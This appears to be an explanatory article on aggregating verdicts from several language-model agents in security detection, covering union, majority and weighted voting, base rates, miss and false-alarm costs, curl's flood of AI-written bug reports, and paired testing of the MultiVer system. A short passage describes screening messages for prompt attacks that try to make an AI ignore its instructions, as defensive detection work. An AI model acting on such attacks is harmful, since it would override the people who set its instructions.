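# Combining the verdicts of several language-model agents in security analysis: how union, majority and weighted voting change missed detections and false alarms

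## Verdicts, two kinds of error and the rules for voting

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to an input. Security teams and researchers use such models to judge whether source code, web pages, messages and network logs contain anything dangerous. An *agent* is a language model with a prompt, a role and sometimes tools, such as a search over log files. It examines an item and returns a *verdict* on it. Because a single agent makes mistakes, many systems collect several verdicts on the same item, from different agents or from repeated runs of one. These agents or runs form an *ensemble*, and an *aggregation rule* turns their verdicts into one decision.

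That decision can be wrong by missing a real threat or by flagging something harmless. Aggregation rules differ mainly in how they trade one error against the other.

### Verdicts in four security tasks

In code review, the item is typically a function, a file or a proposed change, and the agent judges whether it contains a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. *Recall Without Discrimination* (Rajan, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent reads a change and returns a verdict, and a human or an automated gate acts on the verdict.

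Phishing web pages imitate a legitimate site to collect passwords or card details. *PhishDebate* (Li, Manickam and colleagues, 2025) describes a detection system in which each agent returns a claim (phishing or legitimate), a confidence between 0 and 1, and the evidence for the claim.

A third task is to screen messages sent to an AI system for *prompt attacks*, which try to make the system ignore its instructions or safety rules. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, ask each model for a true-or-false answer and a confidence of high, medium or low, then convert the pair into a score. "Safe" with high confidence becomes 0, "attack" with high confidence becomes 1, and the four less certain answers become 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A cut-off of 0.5 reproduces the true-or-false answer, and a lower cut-off also flags messages that the model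 called safe with less confidence.

The last task is alert triage. A company's monitoring software raises an alert whenever activity matches a suspicious pattern, and most alerts turn out to have an innocent cause. The agent either escalates the alert to a human analyst or dismisses it, in which case nobody may look at it again. In the system that Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues designed (*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, 2026), the agents label each alert "True Positive" or "False Positive". These labels can be confusing because they describe the alert, not whether the agent was right. If an agent labels a real attack "False Positive", the agent has made a false negative error, because it has dismissed a threat.

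All four tasks come down to the same choice, to flag the item or not.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose an agent examines 200 messages to a chatbot, 20 of which are attacks. It flags 34 messages, including 16 of the attacks.

| | Real threat | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 16 hits (true positives, TP) | 18 false alarms (false positives, FP) | 34 |
| **Not flagged** | 4 misses (false negatives, FN) | 162 correct dismissals (true negatives, TN) | 166 |
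| **Total** | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The common measures of a detector are all ratios of these counts.

*Recall* is the share of real threats that the agent flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 16 / 20 = 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. Google also calls recall "probability of detection" in its developer documentation.

The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless items that the agent flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 18 / 180 = 10%.

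*Precision* is the share of flags that are right, TP / (TP + FP). Here it is 16 / 34, or about 47%, so more than half of this agent's flags are wrong. Its false-alarm rate is only 10% because that rate divides the false alarms by all the harmless messages rather than by the flags, which are what an analyst has to read.

*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 0.59 here. It also equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), so it gives misses and false alarms equal weight and ignores correct dismissals. A detector that misses nothing can therefore still score well below 1. Chen's *Evaluation criteria* gives an example with 8 hits, 5 false alarms and no misses, where F1 is 16/21, or about 0.76.

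*Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right, here (16 + 162) / 200 = 89%. It is a poor guide when threats are rare. A program that dismissed all 200 messages would catch no threats but would still be right 180 times, for an accuracy of 90%, which is higher than the agent's.

For alert triage, Tsegai and colleagues add two measures that matter to security teams. *Investigation load* is the share of all items that go to an analyst (34 / 200 = 17% in the example). *Negative predictive value* is the share of dismissed items that are harmless (162 / 166, or about 98%). Either measure can mislead on its own, because dismissing everything reduces the load to zero, and negative predictive value stays high for almost any detector when threats are scarce.

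### The base rate and the chance line

The *base rate* is the share of all examined items that are real threats, 10% in the example. Recall and the false-alarm rate do not depend on it, since each looks at only one column of the table. Precision does. If the same agent examined 2,000 messages containing the same 20 attacks, it would still catch 16 of them, but at a false-alarm rate of 10% it would also flag 198 of the 1,980 harmless messages. Precision would fall from 47% to about 7%, though nothing about the agent had changed. In general:

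precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Axelsson (1999) applied this formula, a form of Bayes' theorem, to software that detects computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson assumed a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so that 20 records in a million are hostile. A detector that caught every hostile record and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000 would be right in about two thirds of its alarms. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, it would be right in about 2%. Recall affects precision much less in this setting. At the lower false-alarm rate, reducing recall from 100% to 70% lowers precision only from about 66% to about 58%.

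This is a reason to be cautious about published precision figures. Li and colleagues used test sets of 500 phishing and 500 legitimate pages, a base rate of 50%. Attacks made up about 17% of the messages that Le and colleagues used and 18% of the alerts in the test by Tsegai and colleagues. A team whose own traffic contains one threat in a thousand items should expect far lower precision from the same detector, even if its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same.

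Detectors are often plotted with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1. A detector that gives only yes-or-no verdicts is a single point, and the example agent is at (0.1, 0.8). A detector that flags nothing is in the bottom left corner, one that flags everything is in the top right, and a perfect one would be in the top left. An agent that returns a score has one point for each cut-off, and these points form its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

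The diagonal from bottom left to top right is the *chance line*, where recall equals the false-alarm rate. A program that flags 30% of messages at random falls on this line. On average it catches 6 of the 20 attacks and flags 54 of the 180 harmless messages, so 6 of its 60 flags, or 10%, are right. This equals the base rate, so a flagged message is no more likely to be an attack than any other. The same is true all along the line, even at the top, where recall is highest. High recall therefore means little without the false-alarm rate. A detector below the line is worse than random, and, as Axelsson points out, its user would do better to reverse its decisions.

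### What an ensemble can consist of

Engineers had to combine verdicts long before language models existed. *Diversity and Adjudication* (Boiten, 2015) distinguishes replication, where a system runs identical copies of a program, from diversity, where it runs different programs written to the same specification. Ensembles of language models can use either approach. Boiten calls the step from several outcomes to one *adjudication*.

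The most direct form of diversity is to use different models. Zibaeirad (2025), in *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities*, asked ten models yes-or-no questions about Linux kernel code, reasoning that different model families are good at spotting different types of flaw. If so, one model can catch what another misses.

Agents can also share one model and differ in their role or in what they read. Li and colleagues give one agent a web page's address, another its HTML code and a third its visible text, and ask a fourth whether the page impersonates a known brand. In *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), three agents read the same source code, but one reasons deductively (from general rules), one inductively (from examples) and one abductively (towards the most likely explanation). Both designs give each agent a narrow task in the hope that it will find evidence a general reading would miss.

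Repeated runs of one agent are closer to replication. Identical copies of an ordinary program should agree, and if they do not, at least one is faulty. But language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model with the same prompt can flag a piece of code in one run and pass it in the next. Both *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) and *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describe this behaviour in vulnerability scanning. A vote over several runs can average out some of the randomness. One method that Tsegai and colleagues study investigates each alert three separate times and takes a vote. They raise the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, so that the three investigations do not simply repeat each other.

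### The voting rules

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, examine one message, and only A flags it. The voting rule then determines whether the ensemble flags the message.

The simplest rules only count flags. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) gives their standard form for networks of sensors, and it carries over directly: write 1 for each agent that flags the item and 0 for each that does not, add up, and flag the item if the sum is at least *k*. This is the *k-of-n* rule, and *k* is the *vote threshold*. *Union voting* is the case *k* = 1, where one flag is enough. *Unanimity* is the case *k* = *n*. *Majority voting* requires more than half of the agents, so two out of three or three out of four. (The sensor paper puts the majority at *k* = *n*/2, which for an even number of agents lets a tie count as a flag. It is worth checking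 which version a study uses.)

| Rule | Condition with three agents | Message flagged only by A |
|---|---|---|
| Union (1 of 3) | at least one flag | flagged |
| Majority (2 of 3) | at least two flags | not flagged |
| Unanimity (3 of 3) | three flags | not flagged |
| Weighted (A 0.5, B 0.25, C 0.25) | flags add up to more than 0.4 | flagged, with a sum of 0.5 |

With three agents these are the only possible thresholds. Larger ensembles allow more, and Zibaeirad, using ten models, tries thresholds from 30% to 80% agreement. Like a single agent, an ensemble has a recall and a false-alarm rate, so each threshold adds a point to the plot. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never lower it.

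*Weighted voting* gives some agents' verdicts more weight than others'. With the weights in the table, the vote flags a function only if A flags it or B and C both do. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) uses a rule with the same effect. One model reads the raw code, a second reads a tree of its grammatical structure, and a third reads a graph of the orders in which its statements can run. The rule flags the function if the first model does or if the other two both do.

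Weights can also apply to scores. Le and colleagues multiply each model's score by its weight, add the results and flag the message if the total exceeds a cut-off. Suppose A labels the message an attack with high confidence (1.0), B labels it safe with low confidence (0.4) and C labels it safe with medium confidence (0.2). With equal weights of one third, the total is about 0.53. This exceeds a cut-off of 0.5, so the ensemble flags the message even though two of its three members labelled it safe. A majority vote would have labelled it safe because it ignores B's low confidence.

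Some systems use debate instead of voting. In Li and colleagues' system, four agents argue and a fifth, the judge, reads their arguments and decides. The three agents in *Three Heads Are Better Than One* debate when their first judgments conflict. Debate can take the agents' reasons into account, which counting votes cannot. However, Boiten warns that a complex adjudicator may itself fail, and this concern applies to a language model acting as judge.

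### Verdicts and findings

So far each agent has answered one question about one item, and it was obvious which answers to count together. Vulnerability scanners often return *findings* instead, each stating that a particular flaw exists at a particular place. A scan of one file may produce no findings or a dozen, so counting votes first requires working out which findings from different agents describe the same flaw.

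Suppose three agents read a file. A reports that line 40 accepts a web address from the user without checking it. B reports that line 88 sends a request to an unchecked address. C describes the same weakness without naming a line and also mentions that the file contains a password. If votes are counted per file, all three are for "vulnerable". If they are counted per finding, the address flaw gets three votes and the password gets one, but only if the three reports of the address flaw are matched to each other. If they are treated as separate findings, each gets one vote. Majority voting would then discard a flaw that all three agents found, and union voting would report it three times.

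The simplest way to match findings is an exact key. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a benchmark from the security company Snyk, compares findings across repeated runs by vulnerability type, file and line. This takes little computation and is repeatable, but such a key would count A's and B's reports as different findings.

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, call matching reports to flaws the hardest part of scaling up their study. They first split reports that cover several flaws. They then use the file, line, title and description to look up recorded flaws that might match, and a separate pass assigns each report to one of these or proposes a new entry. Each model run gets credit for a given flaw at most once. Under their instructions for spotting duplicates, the same type of flaw in a different location counts as a different flaw, which helps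 avoid merging distinct flaws.

In *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), a language model compares each finding with a list of known flaws and may name several possible matches. An algorithm then pairs findings with flaws one to one, making as many pairs as possible, so repeated reports of one flaw count as a single success. The same procedure can merge the findings of several runs into one list, which amounts to union voting on findings.

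A false-alarm rate cannot be calculated for findings, because it requires a count of harmless items and nobody can count the flaws that a program does not have. Galea Curmi and Wilde therefore report a *false-report rate*, the share of reports that reviewers rejected, could not resolve or could not put to a practical test. Its denominator is the number of reports, so it equals one minus precision when every unsettled report is counted as wrong, and it cannot place a scanner on the plot of recall against false-alarm rate. Recall is uncertain too, because the full set of flaws in a real program is usually unknown, and a finding that matches nothing on the list of known flaws may be a real flaw that the people who made the list missed.

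## Set the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm

A missed vulnerability can let an attacker in, while a false alarm only takes up a reviewer's time. A breach usually costs far more than a review, so a security team should accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. This asymmetric-cost argument is a common defence of detectors that flag widely, and *MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) uses it to defend union voting.

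How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on the two costs, the detector's recall and false-alarm rate, and the base rate.

### When to flag a single item

Write C_miss for the cost of a miss, C_FA for the cost of a false alarm and *p* for the probability that a particular item is a real threat. Flagging the item risks a false alarm, at an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FA. Leaving it unflagged risks a miss, at an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Flagging is at least as cheap when (1 − *p*) × C_FA ≤ *p* × C_miss, which rearranges to:

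*p* ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the team should flag items that are at least 50% likely to be threats. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the cut-off falls to 1%.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule. Under the rule, it can be right to treat an item as a threat even when it is probably harmless, just as a bank may refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Only the ratio of the costs matters, because multiplying them all by the same number changes no decision. Elkan also points out that a cost can be time rather than money. A team can therefore use one review as its unit and ask how many reviews it would do to avoid one miss.

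An easy mistake is to measure these costs from different starting points. Elkan gives the example of a published loan dataset whose cost table lists 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. The bank has the same cash after either refusal, so the two entries should be equal. The same mistake can occur in security because reviewers spend time on correct flags as well as on false alarms. Suppose every review costs 1 and an unflagged threat causes a loss of *L*. Catching the threat then saves *L* − 1, which is the value to use for C_miss, and the cut-off simplifies to 1 / *L*.

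The loss *L* is an average over all missed flaws, most of which never lead to a breach. If one missed flaw in 1,000 leads to a breach that costs as much as 50,000 reviews, the average loss is 50 reviews. *L* also varies between items. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment, so the bank should be more suspicious of large payments. By the same reasoning, a team could set a lower cut-off for a login page than for a script that only its own developers run.

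The rule also needs a probability that is right for the team's own code, and a score that was accurate on a test set may not be. Elkan proves how to convert a probability from one base rate to another, assuming that nothing else about the threats and the harmless items changes. The conversion is simplest in odds, which are *p* / (1 − *p*):

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate)

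Suppose an agent's scores are accurate probabilities on a test set where half of the functions are vulnerable, but only 1% of the team's own functions are. A score of 0.9 means the odds that a function is vulnerable are 9 to 1 on the test set, but 9 to 99 in the team's code, a probability of about 8%. If the team considers one miss as bad as 45 false alarms, it should flag a function when the probability that it is vulnerable exceeds 1/46, or about 2.2%. That corresponds to a score of about 0.69. The cut-off score is well above 0.5, even though the team weighs misses so heavily, because harmless functions outnumber vulnerable ones by 99 to 1 in its code.

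In practice, language models often state their confidence inaccurately. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well twelve models, without tools, could spot fabricated references in scientific bibliographies. It measured each model's calibration error, roughly the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, and classed anything above 0.2 as unreliable. Eight of the twelve exceeded that level. When a classifier ranks items well but gives inaccurate probabilities, Elkan recommends finding the cut-off by experiment. For a security team, this means comparing recall and the false-alarm rate at several cut-offs.

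### When to move to a wider setting

A wider setting is one that flags more, for example because it uses a lower cut-off or requires fewer votes. At any setting, the average cost per item is:

base rate × (1 − recall) × C_miss + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate × C_FA

Widening the setting lowers the first term, because recall rises, and increases the second. The saving is larger than the added cost if:

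C_miss / C_FA > (rise in false-alarm rate / rise in recall) × (1 − base rate) / base rate

Suppose a team has 1,000 functions, of which 10 are vulnerable. Its detector has a recall of 0.40 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02 on the strict setting, and 0.80 and 0.20 on the wide setting. The last column shows the result of reviewing every function without the detector.

| | Strict | Wide | Review everything |
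|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Vulnerable functions found | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Harmless functions reviewed | about 20 | 198 | 990 |
| Precision | 17% | 4% | 1% |
| Extra false alarms per extra flaw found, compared with the column to the left | about 5 (compared with no reviews) | about 45 | 396 |

The wide setting finds 4 more flaws than the strict one but requires about 178 more reviews of harmless code, or about 45 per extra flaw. The formula gives the same figure: (0.18 / 0.40) × (0.99 / 0.01) = 44.55. The wide setting is therefore better if avoiding a miss is worth more than about 45 reviews. Above 396 reviews, reviewing everything is better still. Below about 5, even the strict setting is not worth using.

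Precision falls from 17% to 4% overall, and it is only 2.2% among the functions that the wide setting adds, since 4 of those roughly 182 functions are vulnerable. This matches the single-item cut-off for a team that considers one miss as bad as 45 reviews. Under this rule, widening the setting is worthwhile only if the precision of the extra flags alone is above the team's cut-off.

The break-even point depends heavily on the base rate. If only 1 function in 1,000 were vulnerable, the same two settings would break even at about 450 reviews per miss instead of 45.

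*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson's longer version of the 1999 article, gives the original statement of this problem for intrusion detection. It begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is, an error called the base-rate fallacy.

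Computer logs are an even more extreme case. At Axelsson's hypothetical site, only 2 records in 100,000 are hostile, so the last factor in the formula, (1 − base rate) / base rate, is about 50,000. Axelsson concludes that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. Several of the detectors Axelsson reviewed, which had been tested under varied conditions, had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than this site could tolerate.

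### When the detector is no better than chance

On the chance line, recall equals the false-alarm rate, so changing the setting moves both by the same amount. The first factor in the formula is then 1. Widening is therefore worthwhile whenever C_miss / C_FA exceeds (1 − base rate) / base rate, which is 99 in the example.

Suppose a program flags 40% of the functions at random, and the team considers a miss as bad as 200 reviews. By the formula, the team should flag 80% instead, because each extra flaw found adds only 99 false alarms. The same reasoning then takes the team from 80% to 100%, where it reviews everything and has no use for the program. If the team considered a miss only as bad as 50 reviews, it should flag nothing, and would again have no use for the program.

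The argument that a miss costs more than a false alarm cannot justify a detector by itself. On the chance line, any cost ratio that justifies flagging more also justifies reviewing everything without a detector. Anyone who defends a high false-alarm rate by citing the cost of a breach also has to show that the detector lies above the chance line.

Axelsson describes a stricter test for a new setting, which is to compare it with random selection. The team in the example could keep the strict setting and also review a random 18% of the functions it leaves unflagged. This would raise the false-alarm rate to 0.20, the same as at the wide setting, and recall to about 0.51. The wide setting has a recall of 0.80, so its extra flags are better than random picks. If its recall were below 0.51, the strict setting plus random review would be the better choice whatever the cost of a miss.

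### When reviewers have limited time

The formula assigns the same cost to the 200th review of the week as to the first. But most teams have a fixed number of reviewers, and once they are all busy, each additional false alarm displaces another review.

Suppose the team in the example can review only 100 functions. At the strict setting, it reviews about 24 and finds 4 flaws. The wide setting flags 206, and if the team picks 100 of these at random, it finds 3.9 flaws on average, which is no improvement for about four times as much work. If the team can tell which flags are stronger, it can review the strict setting's flags first and use the remaining reviews on the others, finding about 5.7 flaws on average.

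When time is short, the team needs to find as many threats as possible per review. A high cost per miss is a good reason to hire more reviewers or rank the flags, but adding flags that nobody will read does not help.

Kim and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about reference checking, where a person has to confirm each flag before anyone accuses an author. Two of their models had nearly the same recall, 0.906 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.911 for DeepSeek-V3.2, but very different false-alarm rates, 0.154 and 0.702. In 1,000 references of which 20 are fabricated, each model would find about 18 of the fabrications, but Claude would also flag about 151 genuine references and DeepSeek about 688. Several small models flagged more than 95% of all entries, and Kim and colleagues note that a cheap model is not cheap to deploy if people then have to check nearly everything. They also accept that a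 venue with enough reviewers, where a miss does serious harm, might reasonably choose a detector for its recall.

### When reviewers stop trusting the alarms

People may also review less carefully when most alarms are false, which can change the decision. Suppose Axelsson's site has two intrusions a day. Its detector catches 70% of them with one false alarm a day, and a wider setting would catch all of them with 100 false alarms a day. The wider setting adds 165 false alarms for each additional intrusion it catches. Missing a serious intrusion could easily be worse than doing 165 extra reviews, so the formula would favour the wider setting. But Axelsson expected that at 100 false alarms a day, the security officer would no longer react to the alarms at all.

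Such a reaction would undo the benefit of higher recall. In the example of the 1,000 functions, the wide setting flags 8 of the 10 flaws. If frequent false alarms led reviewers to dismiss half of those 8, they would find only 4. Careful reviewers would find at least as many at the strict setting, so no cost per miss could justify the additional work. Attackers can also exploit the effect. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should strike during a building's normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

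The evidence for how quickly people lose trust is indirect. Axelsson found no experiments on intrusion detection and relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships. These studies suggested that most operators lose faith in a device by the time half of its alarms are false. By that standard, even the strict setting in the example, where 83% of flags are wrong, would be unusable.

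### When other people have to do the reviews

In the cases so far, the team that chose the setting also dealt with the consequences of both kinds of error. When someone scans another organisation's code and sends it the results, the sender can flag widely with little effort, but the code's maintainers have to do the reviews.

In September 2025, the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, was receiving three or four security reports a week. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that assessing a report could take anything from hours to several days and usually occupied several of the security team's seven members.

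Language models made up some of the reports at that time. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, shows one with an invented debugging session and a supposedly faulty function that did not exist. According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg tried requiring reporters to declare their use of AI, banning those who used it and shaming them in public, but the reports kept coming. On 1 February 2026 curl ended its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still offers no rewards.

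The invented reports soon became rare, but the workload kept growing. In April 2026, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, roughly the usual share before AI-written reports became common. In May, in a post collected in *Tag Archives*, Stenberg counted more than one report a day and described spending almost every working day on them. In October, the project received about 10 a day for several days, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026.

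Better reports can take longer to assess. A reviewer can quickly dismiss a crash that never happened, but has to study an accurate description of strange behaviour to decide whether an attacker could use it. Stenberg estimates that this takes hours to days per report.

A scan in November 2026 illustrates the difficulty. Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that examines open-source code, reported 45 vulnerabilities to curl. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed 5 of them, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and 3 as not bugs. The fix proposed in the remaining report would have introduced the flaw that the report warned about.

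The precision of this scan is 11% if only vulnerabilities count as correct, and 91% if any real defect does. The lower figure is partly due to the project recently deciding to be stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. The ordinary bugs were worth fixing, so reporting them was less wasteful than raising false alarms, but they still took up the maintainers' time. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so minor.

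Stenberg wrote in May that every vulnerability found in curl in the last few years had been of low or medium severity, so missing one of them would probably cost much less than the breach that the asymmetric-cost argument assumes. However, *High-Quality Chaos* points out that attackers can find the same flaws with the same tools, which makes an unfixed flaw more dangerous than it used to be.

Contrary to Axelsson's prediction, the curl maintainers still assess every report they receive, although well over half do not describe vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) argues in *ignore the slop* that they have no choice, because some reports describe real flaws and ignoring these would leave users exposed. To ease the strain of this work, the project has asked people since 26 October 2026 to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that more volunteers can help. Stenberg (2026) acknowledges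 in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix.

Google went further and, on 1 October 2026, stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the bug bounty for its open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that the company blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google has published no count, so its experience is hard to compare with that of curl, where invented reports had become rare by then.

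*Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) adds that the programme still accepts reports about the software supply chain, and that Google plans to announce its next steps in early 2027. Until then, researchers can submit some findings to the company's other programmes. Anyone who finds a real flaw that those programmes don't cover has less reason to look for or report another. False alarms can therefore lead to misses. The formula leaves out this effect because it assigns a cost to each error separately.

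## Test the agents on vulnerable code and its patched version

A test on vulnerable code alone cannot show whether a detector does better than chance, because a program that flags everything would get a perfect score. The test also needs harmless code, and the hardest kind to recognise as harmless is a vulnerable function that developers have just patched.

In a *paired test*, the agent separately judges each vulnerable function and its patched version. The two versions may differ by a single added check. An agent that reacts to risky operations in general, such as opening a web address, will tend to flag both. To tell them apart, it has to determine whether the operation is safe.

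### Scoring the pairs

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, introduced this kind of scoring with PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions from real security fixes. They suspected that earlier datasets made detectors look better than they were. StarCoder2 had an F1 of 68% on the older BigVul dataset, but the same trained model scored only 3% on PrimeVul.

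The paired part of the dataset contains vulnerable functions and their patched versions, and the two versions in each pair share at least 80% of their text. Each pair has four possible outcomes, shown here with made-up counts for 100 pairs.

| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Patched version | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | flagged | not flagged | 30 |
| Both flagged | flagged | flagged | 50 |
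| Neither flagged | not flagged | not flagged | 15 |
| Reversed | not flagged | flagged | 5 |

Recall is 30 + 50 = 80%, and the false-alarm rate is 50 + 5 = 55%. Both include the 50 pairs where the agent flagged both versions, so these cancel out when one rate is subtracted from the other:

recall − false-alarm rate = correct pairs − reversed pairs = 25 percentage points

This difference is the detector's height above the chance line. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, call it the *net score*. They calculate that a detector which ignored the code and flagged each function with probability *p* would have a net score of zero for any *p*, because it would get *p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs right and reverse the same share.

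The share of correct pairs can mislead without the share of reversed ones. A coin toss gets 25% of pairs right, which is more than 65 of the 68 models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested. On their largest set of pairs, the small model Qwen3-8B got 20.7% right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 17.7%. But Qwen reversed 11.2% and Claude only 1.9%, so Claude had the higher net score (correct minus reversed), with 15.8 points against Qwen's 9.5.

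F1 is even less reliable here. When half of the functions are vulnerable, the detector that ignores the code has a recall of *p* and a precision of one half, so its F1 is 2*p* / (1 + 2*p*). F1 therefore rises with every extra flag and reaches 0.67 when the detector flags everything. Cichoń and Dmitruk ran seven models on six sets of pairs and found that F1 correlated strongly with how often a model flagged both versions (a rank correlation of 0.86) but had almost no relation to the share of correct pairs (0.16). GPT-5.2 had the highest or joint highest F1 on five of the six sets, yet it flagged both versions in 82% of pairs on the largest set.

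### MultiVer's record recall

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerabilities in Python Packages and Their Detection* (Quan, Wang and Li, 2026) describes PyVul, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities in Python packages. In February 2026, Rajan presented MultiVer as the first system to exceed a fine-tuned model's recall on PyVul without itself being fine-tuned, that is, trained further on labelled examples. Rajan used the 202 test-set functions written only in Python, of which 100 were vulnerable and 102 were fixed.

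MultiVer has four agents, which look for security flaws, correctness bugs, performance problems and poor style. An agent can go through three steps:

1. It compares the code with a list of known warning patterns.
2. It retrieves five similar examples and three descriptions of how vulnerabilities arise and how to fix them.
3. It passes all this to Claude Opus 4.5, which returns PASS, WARNING or FAIL with a confidence.

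The style agent uses only the patterns, and the correctness agent calls the model only if the patterns find nothing or the code is complex. The security agent calls the model three times and takes a majority vote.

The main version of MultiVer combines the agents' verdicts by union voting. In the paper's introduction, a flag from any agent counts, but in its methods section, only warnings from the security and correctness agents do. Rajan also tried weighted voting, with weights of 0.45 for security, 0.35 for correctness, 0.15 for performance and 0.05 for style. Each agent's score is its confidence multiplied by the severity of its verdict, which is 0 for PASS, 0.5 for WARNING and 1 for FAIL.

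With union voting, MultiVer averaged 82.7% recall over three runs, compared with 81.3% for a fine-tuned version of the much older GPT-3.5. MultiVer's precision was lower, at 48.8% against 63.9%. Rajan defended this by arguing that a miss is worse than a false alarm. The security agent alone had a recall of 65.7%, so Rajan credited the ensemble with a gain of 17 points.

Rajan reported a detection rate of 91.7% on a second benchmark, SecurityEval, as further support. But all 121 of its samples are vulnerable, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

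### The same results with the patched code included

Rajan later re-examined MultiVer in a revision of the paper, retitled *Recall Without Discrimination*. MultiVer flagged 82.7% of the vulnerable functions and 85.0% of the fixed ones. It classified 48.5% of all functions correctly, and it classified both versions correctly in only 2.0% of the pairs.

The first version had already reported the 85.0% figure and called it the main obstacle to using the system. It also explained that the figure was high because the model could not tell vulnerable code from a patched version with one extra validation call. However, it treated the false alarms as necessary for high recall, while the operating points suggest that the system gained nothing from them.

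| Setting | Recall | False-alarm rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted voting | 37.7% | 35.3% | +2.4 |
| Union voting | 82.7% | 85.0% | −2.3 |
| Union voting without retrieval | 92.0% | 94.1% | −2.1 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |

With about 100 functions per group, each of these differences has a standard error of roughly 4 to 7 points, so none of the three settings can be distinguished from chance. Changing from weighted to union voting raised recall by 45 points and the false-alarm rate by about 50. Removing retrieval raised both rates by about 9 points.

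The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 was a much better detector than MultiVer. On a test set that is half vulnerable, its recall of 81.3% and precision of 63.9% imply a false-alarm rate of about 46%. Its recall was therefore about 35 points higher than its false-alarm rate, whereas random guessing would make the two equal. MultiVer's recall was 1.4 points higher than GPT-3.5's, but its false-alarm rate was about 39 points higher.

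Flagging every function takes no skill, which makes it a useful baseline. On Rajan's 202 functions, 100 of which are vulnerable, it has a recall of 100%, a precision of 49.5% and an F1 of about 66%. MultiVer's F1 was 61.4%. Its precision was 48.8%, slightly below the baseline's, so a flag from MultiVer did not make a function any more likely to be vulnerable. MultiVer cost $0.46 and took 55 seconds per function.

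Besides lacking skill, MultiVer got very few pairs right because it nearly always gave both versions the same verdict. If it had flagged functions at random at the same two rates, it would have got about 12% of pairs right (0.827 × 0.15) instead of 2.0%. Cichoń and Dmitruk found a similar tendency in 64 of the 68 language models they tested, whose two verdicts agreed more often than they would if they were independent. They conclude that the verdicts depend on the text that the two versions share.

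Rajan's revision also notes that the ensemble's 17-point gain was measured only on vulnerable code. The security agent missed 34.3% of the vulnerable functions, so flagging each of those on a coin toss would also have raised recall by about 17 points. To find out whether the other agents contributed anything, Rajan needed to know how many more fixed functions they flagged, but the first version did not give a false-alarm rate for the security agent alone.

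In the revision, Rajan found no association between any of the four agents' flags and the labels, so the vote had no useful information to combine.

### Newer models do better

MultiVer used Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. In the revised paper, Rajan also tested Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as single agents, and both did better than chance.

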